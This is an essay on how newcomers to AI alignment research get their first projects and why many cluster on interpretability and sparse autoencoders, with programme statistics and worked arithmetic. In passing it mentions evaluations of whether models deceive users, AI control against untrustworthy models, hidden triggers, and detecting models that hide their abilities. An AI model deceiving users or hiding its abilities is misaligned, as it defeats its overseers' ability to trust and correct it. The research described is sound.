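# Why newcomers to AI alignment research cluster on the same methods

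## How newcomers enter alignment research and get a first project

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Hundreds of people a year now do their first project in the field, many through courses, hackathons and mentorship programmes outside university departments. Here, a newcomer is anyone doing one of their first alignment projects, whether an undergraduate or a 40-year-old software engineer.

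Newcomers tend to work on whatever method is current. The best-known example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which drew a large part of the 2023 and 2024 cohorts. Within interpretability, many worked on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. Some people think working on the current method is a sensible way to learn the trade, others think newcomers are copying one another, and others think mentorship programmes should correct the mix of methods. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how newcomers get their projects, because much of the choice of method happens before the research starts.

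### The routes in

Self-study is the cheapest route. Free online courses cover the basic arguments, and MATS (2026), the largest of the mentorship programmes, told applicants in January that it looks for an understanding of the field equal to a course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. For technical training, several routes lead to the same curriculum. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that also publishes its exercises online. TARA, a part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends it to technical applicants who want a stronger application. People who have never met may therefore have done the same exercises, which is reason enough to expect their first projects to be somewhat similar even without copying.

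ARENA's summer 2026 round began with an optional week on neural network basics. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week on their own project. Nine of the 26 participants named interpretability as their favourite part, and one named evaluations. But one participant asked whether the course should cut back on interpretability now that the industry's priorities had shifted.

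Hackathons are shorter still. Apart Research runs them over a weekend, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists one on "swarm alignment" for 6–8 November 2026. Each team has until Sunday night to finish and write up its project. Two days is too little time to build new tools, so a team will usually rely on existing code, which is available for the methods that many people already use.

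Fellowships last several weeks or months and pair newcomers with experienced mentors. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. AI Safety Camp is similar. Its teams form around projects the organisers have already selected, and members work about ten hours a week, according to *AI Safety Camp 11*, an events listing from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker. The full-time fellowships include MATS, in Berkeley and London, and two London programmes, Pivotal Research and LASR Labs.

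| Programme | Round | Length and form | Size | What a participant leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | May–June 2026 | 5 weeks, full-time | 26 finishers | Technical skills and a one-week project |
| SPAR | February–May 2026 | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | 130+ projects | A piece of research done with a mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | January–April 2026 | 3 months, part-time, online | 27 projects | A team project and a closing talk |
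| MATS | June–August 2026 | 10–12 weeks, full-time | 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned | A research project, with a possible extension of 6–12 months |
| Pivotal Research | June–August 2026 | 9 weeks, full-time | About 25 fellows | A paper or policy brief |
| LASR Labs | January–April 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time | Teams of 3–4 | A submitted paper |

The programmes have grown quickly. SPAR offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025 and over 130 the following spring, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Places are still scarce. ARENA had 571 applications for its summer round, and Pivotal typically accepts about 3 per cent of applicants. Some people attend more than one programme, and ARENA's alumni include participants in MATS, LASR and Pivotal. Applicants competing for these places need work to show, and the quickest to produce is a small, tidy result using a tool that reviewers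 recognise.

### The methods a newcomer meets

When a neural network processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In practice, researchers try to explain what a model does from these lists and the computations that connect them.

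A single number in the list rarely stands for a single idea. The same number may go up for French text, legal language and semicolons. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. A direction is a particular mixture of the numbers. Researchers try to recover these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

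A toy case has a layer of only three numbers. For a certain sentence the activity is

x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0).

The dictionary holds six features, twice as many as there are numbers:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- d₅ = (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- d₆ = (−0.8, 0, 0.6)

Suppose the SAE activates d₄ with strength 2 and d₃ with strength 1, and leaves the other four at zero. The rebuilt list is

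2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0).

This misses the original by 0.1 in the first position. The reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared misses, is 0.01.

Combining 1.3 of d₁, 1.6 of d₂ and 1.0 of d₃ would give a perfect reconstruction, but it would only repeat the original numbers and explain nothing. The classic way to train an SAE is therefore to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the total strength of the active features. With λ = 0.5, the two-feature version has a loss of 0.01 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.51, and the perfect copy has a loss of 0 + 0.5 × 3.9 = 1.95. Training favours the two-feature version because its total loss is lower, despite its small reconstruction error.

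Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it. If every text that activates d₄ asks for medical advice and every text that activates d₃ is in French, the SAE has turned three opaque numbers into "a medical question, in French". In a real model, the list has thousands of numbers and the dictionary has tens of thousands of features or more, many of which are hard to name neatly.

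Researchers train the SAE without specifying medical questions as a target. A researcher who already has that target in mind can use a more direct method, the linear probe. They collect examples of activity, label each one "medical" or "not medical", and fit a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a threshold of 1, the sentence above scores 0.78 + 1.28 = 2.06, so the probe flags it as medical.

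Those weights are the same direction as d₄, so the probe is the natural comparison for an SAE. Both look for a direction in the same activity, but the probe needs only some labelled examples, whereas the SAE needs a whole dictionary. If an SAE feature detects medical questions no better than the probe does, then building the dictionary was wasted effort for that job, and SAEs have often failed to do better. Unlike probes, though, SAEs could find concepts that nobody thought to label. One AI Safety Camp project set out to study when probes fail on new data or on inputs designed to fool them.

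Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it deceives its user when deception would be advantageous. Most examine only the model's behaviour and need no theory of its internals.

### From reading list to project

Ana, an invented newcomer, is finishing a doctorate in physics. She takes an introductory course and then works through ARENA's exercises in the evenings. By spring she can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trace a simple circuit and fit a probe. She has never set up a debate between two models or tried any of the other alignment work that the syllabus leaves out. She hasn't chosen a method yet, but her skills already suit interpretability best, and SPAR advises applicants to choose projects that match their skills. At a weekend hackathon, her team trains an SAE on a small public model, and she adds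 the write-up to her CV.

Newcomers can apply to MATS, where they compete for places in streams, each a group of projects led by one mentor or team. For the winter 2027 round, applicants to the empirical track filled in a general form, took standard tests of research taste and technical skill, and then ranked the streams they wanted to join. The scoring in the previous summer's round matters for the choice of method because it favoured applicants whose experience was close to the work of the streams they had applied to. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned working analysis, gives the weights for empirical applicants as 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. Before adding these up, the scorers multiplied the research part by 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

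Suppose Ana scores 8 out of 10 on everything. Her total is 8.0 if her experience counts as direct and 6.4 if it counts as distant. Roughly the top 600 applicants went through to the mentors, so that gap could decide whether she is among them. Her SAE weekend helps her most if she now applies to interpretability streams. The factor presumably rewards knowledge of a topic as well as of a tool, so it need not tie anyone to SAEs, but it does give applicants a reason to stay in the area where they started.

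Some mentors set more demanding tasks of their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has supervised more newcomers to interpretability than almost anyone, runs his own selection process alongside the central one (MATS, 2026). In 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up their work. Applicants who complete the task have done a small interpretability project before a programme admits them.

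Ana's biggest decision is how to rank the streams, though she doesn't control the outcome. MATS found that of the 108 people who accepted a place for summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Mentors also rank applicants, and MATS had already determined the available streams by choosing the mentors.

Once she is inside a stream, her freedom depends on who runs it. MATS's stream descriptions for summer 2026 show most of the possible arrangements:

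- In a stream on benchmarks for cyber defence, the mentors assign the direction and leave the fellow "significant tactical freedom".
- In a stream on AI control, which is about keeping a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm, the mentor proposes several projects by default and will also hear the fellow's own ideas.
- In the "megastream", a large group of mentors with a joint application, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try some out, and the organisers assign projects from week two.
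- In a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of goal-directed systems, mentor and fellow talk until they settle on a topic, by week two at the latest.

Suppose Ana joins a stream of the second type and picks an SAE project from a list of four. She has made a real choice, but only among options that someone else wrote.

At SPAR, projects are set earlier, because mentors publish them before anyone applies. Some of the 137 entries on SPAR's spring 2026 list name a tool, such as a project that explores sparse representations in language models "using SAEs". Others leave the method open. The description of one project, on what conception of "self" models have, includes a question and the hope of measuring the answer, but not a way to do so. In autumn 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR notes that well-known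 mentors and organisations usually attract more applicants, so the gap may have more to do with reputation than with methods.

LASR Labs gives newcomers the most explicit practice in choosing a project, though even there the programme supplies the options. Participants spend the first week criticising a handful of projects before they state their preferences, because the programme regards choosing a question as a research skill.

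A cohort could cluster on one method without any newcomer copying another, just because the mentors wrote similar projects and the applicants had worked through the same exercises.

### Which methods were current, and what "fashionable" means

Barez and colleagues give a rough timeline of interpretability research. Work on probes flourished from 2016 to 2019. The 2020 "Circuits" programme treated networks as understandable algorithms built from features. Over the next few years, researchers applied this idea to language models and traced the parts responsible for particular small skills. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract features from models with billions of parameters. These dates are based on published papers, and newcomers' projects may lag behind them by some months.

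A syllabus is a fair guide to the period since. ARENA's additions for summer 2026 included AI control, attribution graphs (maps of how features inside a model combine to produce an output) and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activity). ARENA also added linear probes, the oldest method in the calendar. Its organisers say that leading techniques can become obsolete "within a matter of months".

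Here, a method is called fashionable when its share of new projects grows faster than the evidence for it. For example, suppose a method goes from one new project in twenty to one in four within a year. It was fashionable if the year brought little evidence beyond one striking demonstration, but not if the method beat simple baselines in several independent tests during that time.

Calling a method fashionable is not a criticism. Producing evidence takes people and time, so somebody has to work on a method before there is good evidence for it, and a fashionable method may turn out to be excellent. Some popular methods are not fashionable in this sense, because they are widely used for having proved useful. The definition is hard to apply because, although anyone with a list of projects can count each method's share, the strength of the evidence at a given date is a matter of judgment, and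 informed people judged the early results on SAEs very differently.

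## How concentrated newcomer projects were in 2023 and 2024

The share of newcomers' projects that were on interpretability in 2023 and 2024 varied with the programme and with what people counted. The lowest share, about a fifth, and the highest, almost nine-tenths, came from the same summer.

### Interpretability's share of the work

At ARENA in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported this figure in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), where he argued that too many junior researchers worked in the area. He also found that the students at the last three ML4Good bootcamps at EffiSciences, a French group that trains people in AI safety, all started out interested in interpretability. Segerie, who taught newcomers himself, admitted that he had contributed to the clustering by steering too many people towards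 the area.

These were short end-of-course projects, so the ARENA count is better evidence of what people try first than of what they work on later.

MATS scholars' projects were much less concentrated that summer. The cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of risky model behaviour, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. These figures are approximate, because some projects fell into more than one category and not every scholar presented. The interpretability figure also leaves out any work that MATS didn't class as mechanistic, so it isn't quite comparable with ARENA's, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap between a fifth and seven-eighths.

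By winter 2023–24, interpretability had become the largest area at MATS. That cohort's 63 scholars gave ten-minute talks at a two-day symposium. Interpretability of some kind featured in 52 per cent of the talks and filled the whole first day. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37 per cent, up from about a fifth of projects half a year earlier. MATS thought this share was too high and planned a lower one for the next round.

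The 52 per cent figure is a share of talks, not people. When MATS later described the same cohort by scholars' research, it put interpretability at 44 per cent, evaluations and demonstrations at 18 per cent, and oversight and control at 17 per cent. An eight-point gap is about what one might expect from the change of unit, because two scholars can share one project and one talk can touch on two areas.

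Cohort figures also leave out people who did a project but didn't get into the main programme. That winter, Neel Nanda ran a remote training phase for 30 people. It lasted about a month, included lectures on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Ten people went on to the main programme. The other 20 had also done a small mechanistic interpretability project, but the percentages above don't include them. Most other streams had no such phase, so the cohort figures probably understate how many newcomers tried interpretability.

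The best figure for hackathons is a ratio from Segerie, who found that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. This shows strong demand, but interpretability's share of attendances also depends on how many of the events were on interpretability. If a quarter were, the share would be 3.12 / (3.12 + 3), or 51 per cent. If a tenth were, it would be 26 per cent. Apart Research's totals, more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons by November 2025, combine all topics, so they don't show interpretability's share.

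### Measuring concentration

The largest area's share is a crude measure of concentration, which is how much of a cohort's work falls on a few methods, because it ignores how the rest of the work is distributed. A cohort with 52 per cent of its work in one area and 48 per cent in another is more concentrated than one with 52 per cent in one area and the rest spread over ten, but the largest share is the same in both.

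The effective number of methods takes the whole split into account. To calculate it, square each share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum of squares is the chance that picking a project at random, putting it back and picking again gives two projects from the same area. With five equal areas, that chance is one in five and the effective number is 5.

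Suppose that 52 per cent of a cohort's talks are on interpretability and that four other areas have 12 per cent each. The 52 per cent matches the MATS winter figure, but the even split of the remainder is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The sum is

0.52² + 4 × 0.12² = 0.2704 + 0.0576 = 0.328

and 1 / 0.328 is about 3.0. The cohort has five areas, but it is as concentrated as one with three areas of equal size.

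The answer depends a great deal on how finely someone divides the work. The same cohort can look perfectly even or rather lopsided:

| Categories | Shares | Number of categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability; everything else | 52%, 48% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Interpretability; four other areas | 52%, then 12% each | 5 | 3.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability; other interpretability; four other areas | 37%, 15%, then 12% each | 6 | 4.6 |

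All the rows describe the same projects, sorted into different categories. With two categories, the cohort's effective number is the maximum possible, because interpretability is about as large as everything else combined. Splitting interpretability in two raises the effective number from 3.0 to 4.6, although the cohort is no more diverse. Effective numbers are therefore only useful for comparing cohorts sorted into the same categories.

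MATS's figures by scholar put 44, 18 and 17 per cent of the real winter cohort in the three largest areas and leave 21 per cent unassigned. The effective number of areas was therefore between 3.3, if the remainder was all in one area, and close to 3.9, if it was spread over many tiny ones. For the ARENA projects of June 2023, the effective number is about 1.3, whether the two exceptions were on the same topic or on different ones.

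The measure also requires each project to be counted once, so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. It can't be used on the MATS summer 2023 figures because some of those projects had two labels.

### How many worked on sparse autoencoders

A category as broad as interpretability can hide clustering on a single tool. MATS doesn't appear to have published the share of SAE projects in either of its 2024 cohorts, but its website lists enough papers by cohort for a rough estimate.

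The estimate needs a counting rule. A paper counts as an SAE paper if its title or abstract shows that the researchers built, tested or used SAEs. It counts as an interpretability paper if its main aim is to explain a model's internal workings or to improve the tools for doing so. Applying this rule to the lists that MATS gives for winter 2023–24 and that MATS gives for summer 2024 produces the following counts:

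| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the cohort | 63 | About 90 |
| Papers listed | 19 | 35 |
| Interpretability papers | 9 (47%) | 17 (49%) |
| SAE papers | 2 (11%) | 11 (31%) |
| SAE papers as a share of interpretability papers | 22% | 65% |

Interpretability's share of the papers hardly changed between the two cohorts, but within it, SAE papers rose from 2 of 9 to 11 of 17. An effective number calculated on broad areas would not have shown this change.

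The lists are short, so some of the rise may be due to chance. If the 54 papers had been assigned to the lists at random, the winter list would have had two or fewer of the 13 SAE papers about 8 per cent of the time. Several papers also share mentors and authors, so they aren't independent.

The shares also depend on the rule for counting papers. The winter list includes a paper on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what part of a layer does instead of rewriting its activity. Counting it would raise the winter SAE share to 16 per cent. In the summer list, only seven of the 11 SAE papers are mainly about SAEs themselves, such as new ways to train them or tests of how good they are. The other four use SAEs on a different problem, such as removing knowledge of dangerous biology from a model. Counting only the first seven would give a summer share of 20 per cent. The interpretability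 share depends just as much on what is counted. Three more summer papers train or test probes on a model's internal activity but are mainly about something else, such as hidden triggers or attacks on fine-tuning services. Including them would bring interpretability to 20 of 35 papers, or 57 per cent.

Counting papers is also a poor way to count people, because a productive pair of scholars can co-author several. The summer list names 50 different fellows, and 16 of them have at least one SAE paper. Since the cohort had about 90 people, at least 18 per cent worked on SAEs. The true share could be higher, because about 40 fellows have no listed paper. If all of them had worked on SAEs, the share would be 62 per cent, which is hard to believe. If they had worked on SAEs at the same rate as the listed fellows, it would be 32 per cent.

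MATS planned for 35 per cent of scholar research that summer to be on interpretability, which includes work on SAEs. If the cohort came close to that plan, SAE users can't have made up much more than a third of it. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of the summer 2024 cohort worked on SAEs.

The plan also suggests how far a list of papers can overstate interpretability's share. Of the 50 named fellows, 25 have an interpretability paper. If about 32 of the 90 scholars worked on interpretability, as planned, then nearly four in five of them are on the list, compared with a little over two in five of everyone else. Perhaps interpretability projects turn into papers more quickly, or perhaps scholars in governance, which had at least four mentors that summer, write things that MATS doesn't list as papers. Or more scholars may have worked on interpretability than planned.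 The winter list shows no sign of a large distortion, since its 47 per cent falls between MATS's own figures of 44 and 52 per cent.

The lists are incomplete. MATS says its general research page "highlights" projects, and at least one SAE project is missing from the summer list. According to *Can Rager*, MATS's profile of one of its fellows, Rager and his collaborators launched SAE Bench, a set of tests for interpretability tools, during that cohort. Adding it would make 12 SAE papers out of 36, or 33 per cent. It wouldn't change the number of people, because Rager and his fellow scholar Adam Karvonen already appear on other SAE papers. Rager had followed much the same route as Ana, the invented newcomer, from a physics degree through ARENA and AI Safety Camp to work on the insides of language models.

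The SAE work was unevenly spread across mentors. The cohort had 40 mentors, but Nanda or his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy co-authored seven of the 11 summer papers. Nanda has since said that he had mainly wanted SAE projects, which helps explain the topics in his own stream. His preference explains little about the other streams, where most fellows worked on something else.

Newcomers who took up SAEs in 2024 were partly building on the work of a recent newcomer. Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS fellow, was first author on a September 2023 paper that used SAEs to find interpretable features in language models, some months before the winter cohort began.

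### Whether senior researchers clustered too

A high share among newcomers would mean little if experienced researchers had made the same choices. There is less evidence about what experienced researchers chose than about what newcomers chose.

Sudden crowding is common in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic. Diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators, rose from 128 of 8,733 papers in 2022 (1.5 per cent) to 1,696 of 14,399 in 2024 (11.8 per cent). Other topics, such as reinforcement learning, grew steadily without a comparable jump. The rise of SAEs at MATS was not unusually fast by comparison. SAEs did reach a higher share, at 31 per cent of listed papers, but a cohort of 90 people working on AI safety covers far fewer topics than five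 general conferences, and topics in a narrower field tend to have larger shares. The conference papers come from both students and senior researchers, so they can't be used to tell whether newcomers cluster more than senior researchers do.

Closer to alignment, most of the evidence is qualitative. In April 2024, a month after the winter scholars finished, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described mechanistic interpretability as "a small field", though a fast-growing one. More than a third of the talks at MATS had just featured mechanistic interpretability. Newcomers may therefore have favoured it more than other researchers did, but "small" could easily mean small compared with machine learning as a whole. Within mechanistic interpretability, experienced researchers had taken up the same tool as the newcomers, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In an invited conference talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*,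 Nanda (2024) called SAEs "a big focus" of the subfield's recent work.

Segerie was less confident that interpretability was over-represented among senior researchers than among junior ones. He noted that Redwood Research and the company Conjecture had partly moved away from it, while Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had new, active teams and Anthropic still had one. A commenter who strongly disagreed with his case against interpretability accepted that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. The commenter relied on Segerie's numbers, however, so this agreement isn't independent evidence.

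The most direct comparison is between MATS scholars and their mentors. In winter 2023–24, about 8 of the 23 mentors (35 per cent) worked on mechanistic interpretability, by one mentor's rough count, and 37 per cent of the scholars' talks were on it. These shares are less comparable than they look because streams differ in size. Nanda alone had 10 of the 63 scholars, so he considered the number of scholars a better measure than the number of mentors. MATS had also selected these mentors, so they aren't a fair sample of the field.

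Interpretability was the most popular area among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors who wanted to take part in the next two rounds of MATS. Even a winter scholar with no preference, placed with a mentor at random, would have had about a one-in-three chance of working on mechanistic interpretability.

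## The case for starting on the popular method

Newcomers who could choose their topic also had practical reasons to choose interpretability. A first project has to finish within weeks and on a small budget. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks and $12,000 of computing, and a hackathon team has a weekend and whatever it can run for free. Beginners need to find out quickly when an experiment isn't working, because they lack the experience to foresee it.

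Nanda has argued for years that interpretability meets these conditions. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (2023), written for an Apart Research hackathon, he said the bar for entry "can be much lower than other areas of alignment". In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he called it an "unusually easy field to learn about on your own", citing plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and short feedback loops. He advises beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Someone whose experiment needs human judges or a newly trained model may wait days for a result.

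### What the tools save

Much of this ease comes from work other people have already done. The ARENA exercises save a beginner from designing a curriculum, and they come with solutions, so someone studying alone can check their code. Nanda points beginners to these exercises for building a small language model from scratch. He also lists SAEs among four essential techniques, but expects beginners only to write code that uses an SAE, which is much easier than training one.

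TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda created, loads a language model and lets the user read and change the model's internal activity as it runs. Without it, a beginner would have to find where each model's code keeps that activity and write more code to intercept it. For the hackathon, Nanda suggested copying from his demonstration notebooks and running them on Google Colab, which offers free use of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing.

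SAEs were not an obvious choice for someone with little money, since they can be expensive and difficult to train, unlike probes, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Gemma Scope*. On a small model, though, the expense is minor. Joseph Bloom, a MATS fellow, wrote in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) that training one SAE had taken him about 20 hours and perhaps $10 of computing, and that a smaller one now took three hours. Learning to train them well was harder. Some features never activate and others activate almost all the time, and Bloom wrote that avoiding both problems at once had felt like "a bit of an art form". He published 12 trained SAEs with code for loading them, so that other people could skip this stage. The software library SAELens (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) can load many such releases and train new SAEs.

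Newcomers who wanted SAEs for larger models had no realistic alternative to downloading them. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training them took over a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of model activity, enough to fill roughly 1,000 large hard drives. Google's 2025 successor to that release, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

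Someone with a trained SAE still has to find out what its features mean. Neuronpedia, Lin and Bloom's website for this work, already had more than 600,000 feature pages when they presented it in *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024). Each page shows the texts that activate a feature most, and users can test the feature on their own text. Beginners therefore don't have to generate and store these pages themselves. According to the site's *Introduction*, its tools are now free and require "no setup and no GPU". The site has also added newer methods alongside SAEs.

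Lists of open problems help newcomers choose a good question, which Nanda considers one of the slowest skills to learn. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) grades problems from A to D. He guessed that a beginner with some preparation could do an A problem in a few days to two weeks, and that a C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship. Jay Bailey's *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* lets readers scan the problems, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work.

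Apollo Research published a newer list in 2024 that included many ideas about SAEs and the related transcoders. It names the team member behind each idea and invites readers to get in touch. One question on the list was whether SAEs learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A researcher with an SAE trained on GPT-4 replied in the comments that only 286 of the SAE's 256,000 features had a near-opposite. A beginner working alone might have spent a week finding that out.

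A shared list also leads its readers to similar projects. Nanda's original list didn't mention SAEs. In July 2024 he stopped recommending it, citing the omission as an example of how dated it was, and called SAEs one of the more interesting areas. Readers who took his advice and looked for a newer list would have found Apollo's, or the one Nanda wrote for Gemma Scope, which is entirely about what to do with SAEs.

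The timing suggests that the tools contributed to the clustering at MATS. Neuronpedia lists four releases of SAEs for GPT-2 Small between February and June 2024, just before or at the start of the summer cohort in which SAE papers became common. Gemma Scope came out in August, too late to explain most of that cohort's choices. But mentors, including Nanda, wanted SAE projects during the same months, so the dates can't show how much of the clustering was due to the tools.

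Newcomers also influenced which tools people built. The method's popularity attracted tools, which made it easier for the next cohort to use. Bloom released a set of SAEs while at MATS, and *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) released another from fellows there. McGrath's proposal *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders* (2024) asked for $10,000 to train more, starting with GPT-2 Small "for MATS scholars". Nanda gave $4,000 of the $4,025 raised and said he expected his own scholars to benefit along with the rest of the field.

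### Two first projects compared

Suppose Ana, the hypothetical physicist, has learned the basics and has two ideas. One is to find which SAE features in GPT-2 Small tend to activate together, a starter project that Bloom suggested. The other is to test whether an AI agent that delegates part of a task passes on the user's restrictions, such as "don't email anyone". She has no mentor for the second idea and can't find suitable code or test cases.

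The hours below are estimates made for this comparison. Nobody measured them.

| Step | Features that activate together | Restrictions lost in delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | 2 hours: choose from a list | 25 hours: read earlier work and define a lost restriction |
| Get code running | 2 hours: adapt a demonstration notebook | 20 hours: build a setup in which one agent briefs another |
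| Get materials | 1 hour: download an SAE and some text | 40 hours: write and check test tasks |
| Get a first result | 3 hours: record the features and plot the pairs | 5 hours: run the tasks and score them |
| Check the result | 4 hours: read examples and compare with chance | 30 hours: check the scores by hand and discard faulty tasks |
| **Total** | **12 hours** | **120 hours** |

The SAE project would take about 12 hours, the same time Nanda gives applicants for their research task. The delegation project would take three working weeks, roughly what he expects a B problem to take. Neither figure includes learning the basics, for which he allows up to 200 hours.

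Nanda tells people who have moved beyond throwaway projects to work in one- or two-week sprints and drop an idea after each sprint unless it looks promising. In a two-week sprint of 80 hours, Ana could get first results on six SAE ideas but couldn't finish a first test of the delegation idea.

The difference matters because most first ideas fail. Suppose one in four leads to something worth pursuing, and Ana can spend 240 hours of a fellowship trying things out. In that time she could do two projects from scratch, with a 44 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75²), or 20 projects with released tools, with a chance above 99 per cent. But this calculation overstates the chance for the SAE projects because it treats the attempts as independent. If SAEs are poor at finding what she wants, many of the 20 will fail for the same reason.

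Coding assistants have probably narrowed the gap. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said his latest MATS group was notably more productive than earlier ones, and guessed that language models were the main reason. He thought coding assistants were better at building prototypes than at working in large, old codebases, and a newcomer's project mostly needs prototypes. If an assistant cut Ana's time on code and test tasks by three-quarters, the delegation project would take 75 hours. That is still about six times as long as the SAE project, because she would have to settle the question and check the result herself.

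### Mentors, peers and employers

Mentors can give better help with methods they know. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), Nanda offered each pair of fellows one and a half hours of mentoring a week, or 18 hours over a 12-week programme. A mentor who didn't know the pair's method could spend much of that time learning it. Nanda also regards pressing his scholars to abandon failing projects as one of the most valuable things he does for them, and that's hard to do without knowing what failure looks like for the method.

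Peers can also catch mistakes. Within a day of Bloom's release, a reader found an error in his code for "ghost gradients", a trick Anthropic had described only the month before for reviving features that never activate. Bloom ran further tests and found that the SAEs were still quite good, but some of the improvement he had credited to the trick came from using a smaller dictionary. If nobody else had been using the method, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

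Some people who like SAEs have asked whether the method works at all, though a crowd that likes the same method might be better at finding bugs than at raising that question. In the discussion under the Neuronpedia announcement, a reader asked how anyone would notice if SAEs were finding patterns in the text instead of in the model. The person who replied cited an Anthropic test on a model with random weights, where the features looked noticeably different, but acknowledged that the question was far from settled.

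The evidence on jobs comes from yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) at MATS, who reported on 31 interviews with senior researchers, funders and other leaders in AI safety. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an agenda that already exists. Connectors develop new agendas, and amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, as did technical organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers first and iterators second. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few existing directions to a wide range of speculative new ones.

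This was encouraging for someone like Ana. Even inexperienced iterators can be useful to a team with many experiments to run, whereas connectors usually need a long time before they produce much. yams and colleagues thought iterators might begin by working on something "simply because they've heard it's useful" and become more discerning later. MATS decided to favour iterators in its selection. In the comments, one of the report's writers recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

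The interviews are weaker evidence for choosing the most popular method. Employers wanted people to work on existing agendas, but evaluations and AI control had existing agendas too. Another commenter doubted that a hundredth interpretability researcher would add as much as the earlier ones. The reply was that the interviewees' agendas were varied and that each could probably absorb more than 100 iterators, given enough managers and money. The interviewees also mostly spoke for organisations that already had an agenda. A third commenter wrote that asking them how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviewees disagreed about future needs, which matter more to a newcomer who won't be looking for a job for another year.

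A popular field can also bring faster promotion, but mainly to people who arrive early. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he joined interpretability when there was a lot of excitement but the field was tiny, and that people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members. Someone who joined in 2024 had many more people ahead of them.

### When a first project is only training

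The main objection is that a method can be easy to start on without being important. Nanda, for example, said that his list of 200 problems concentrated on those where he thought progress would be easiest, and that many important problems were less concrete. In the Wiblin interview he said that interpretability probably attracts too many people compared with other safety work, partly because its puzzles are so appealing and its teaching materials are better. He advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

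His answer is that a first project is training. He wrote in the introduction to the 200 problems that if a project flops but its author gains skills and experience, "that's still a big win". Much of what Ana learns from her SAE project, such as how to design a comparison, look for bugs and doubt a pleasing result, would be useful elsewhere. Tuning an SAE's sparsity is a narrower skill. Bloom has moved on to related problems, and MATS now describes him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, where his team has studied ways to detect models that hide their abilities. But he is one successful fellow, and his career doesn't show how well such skills carry over for everyone else.

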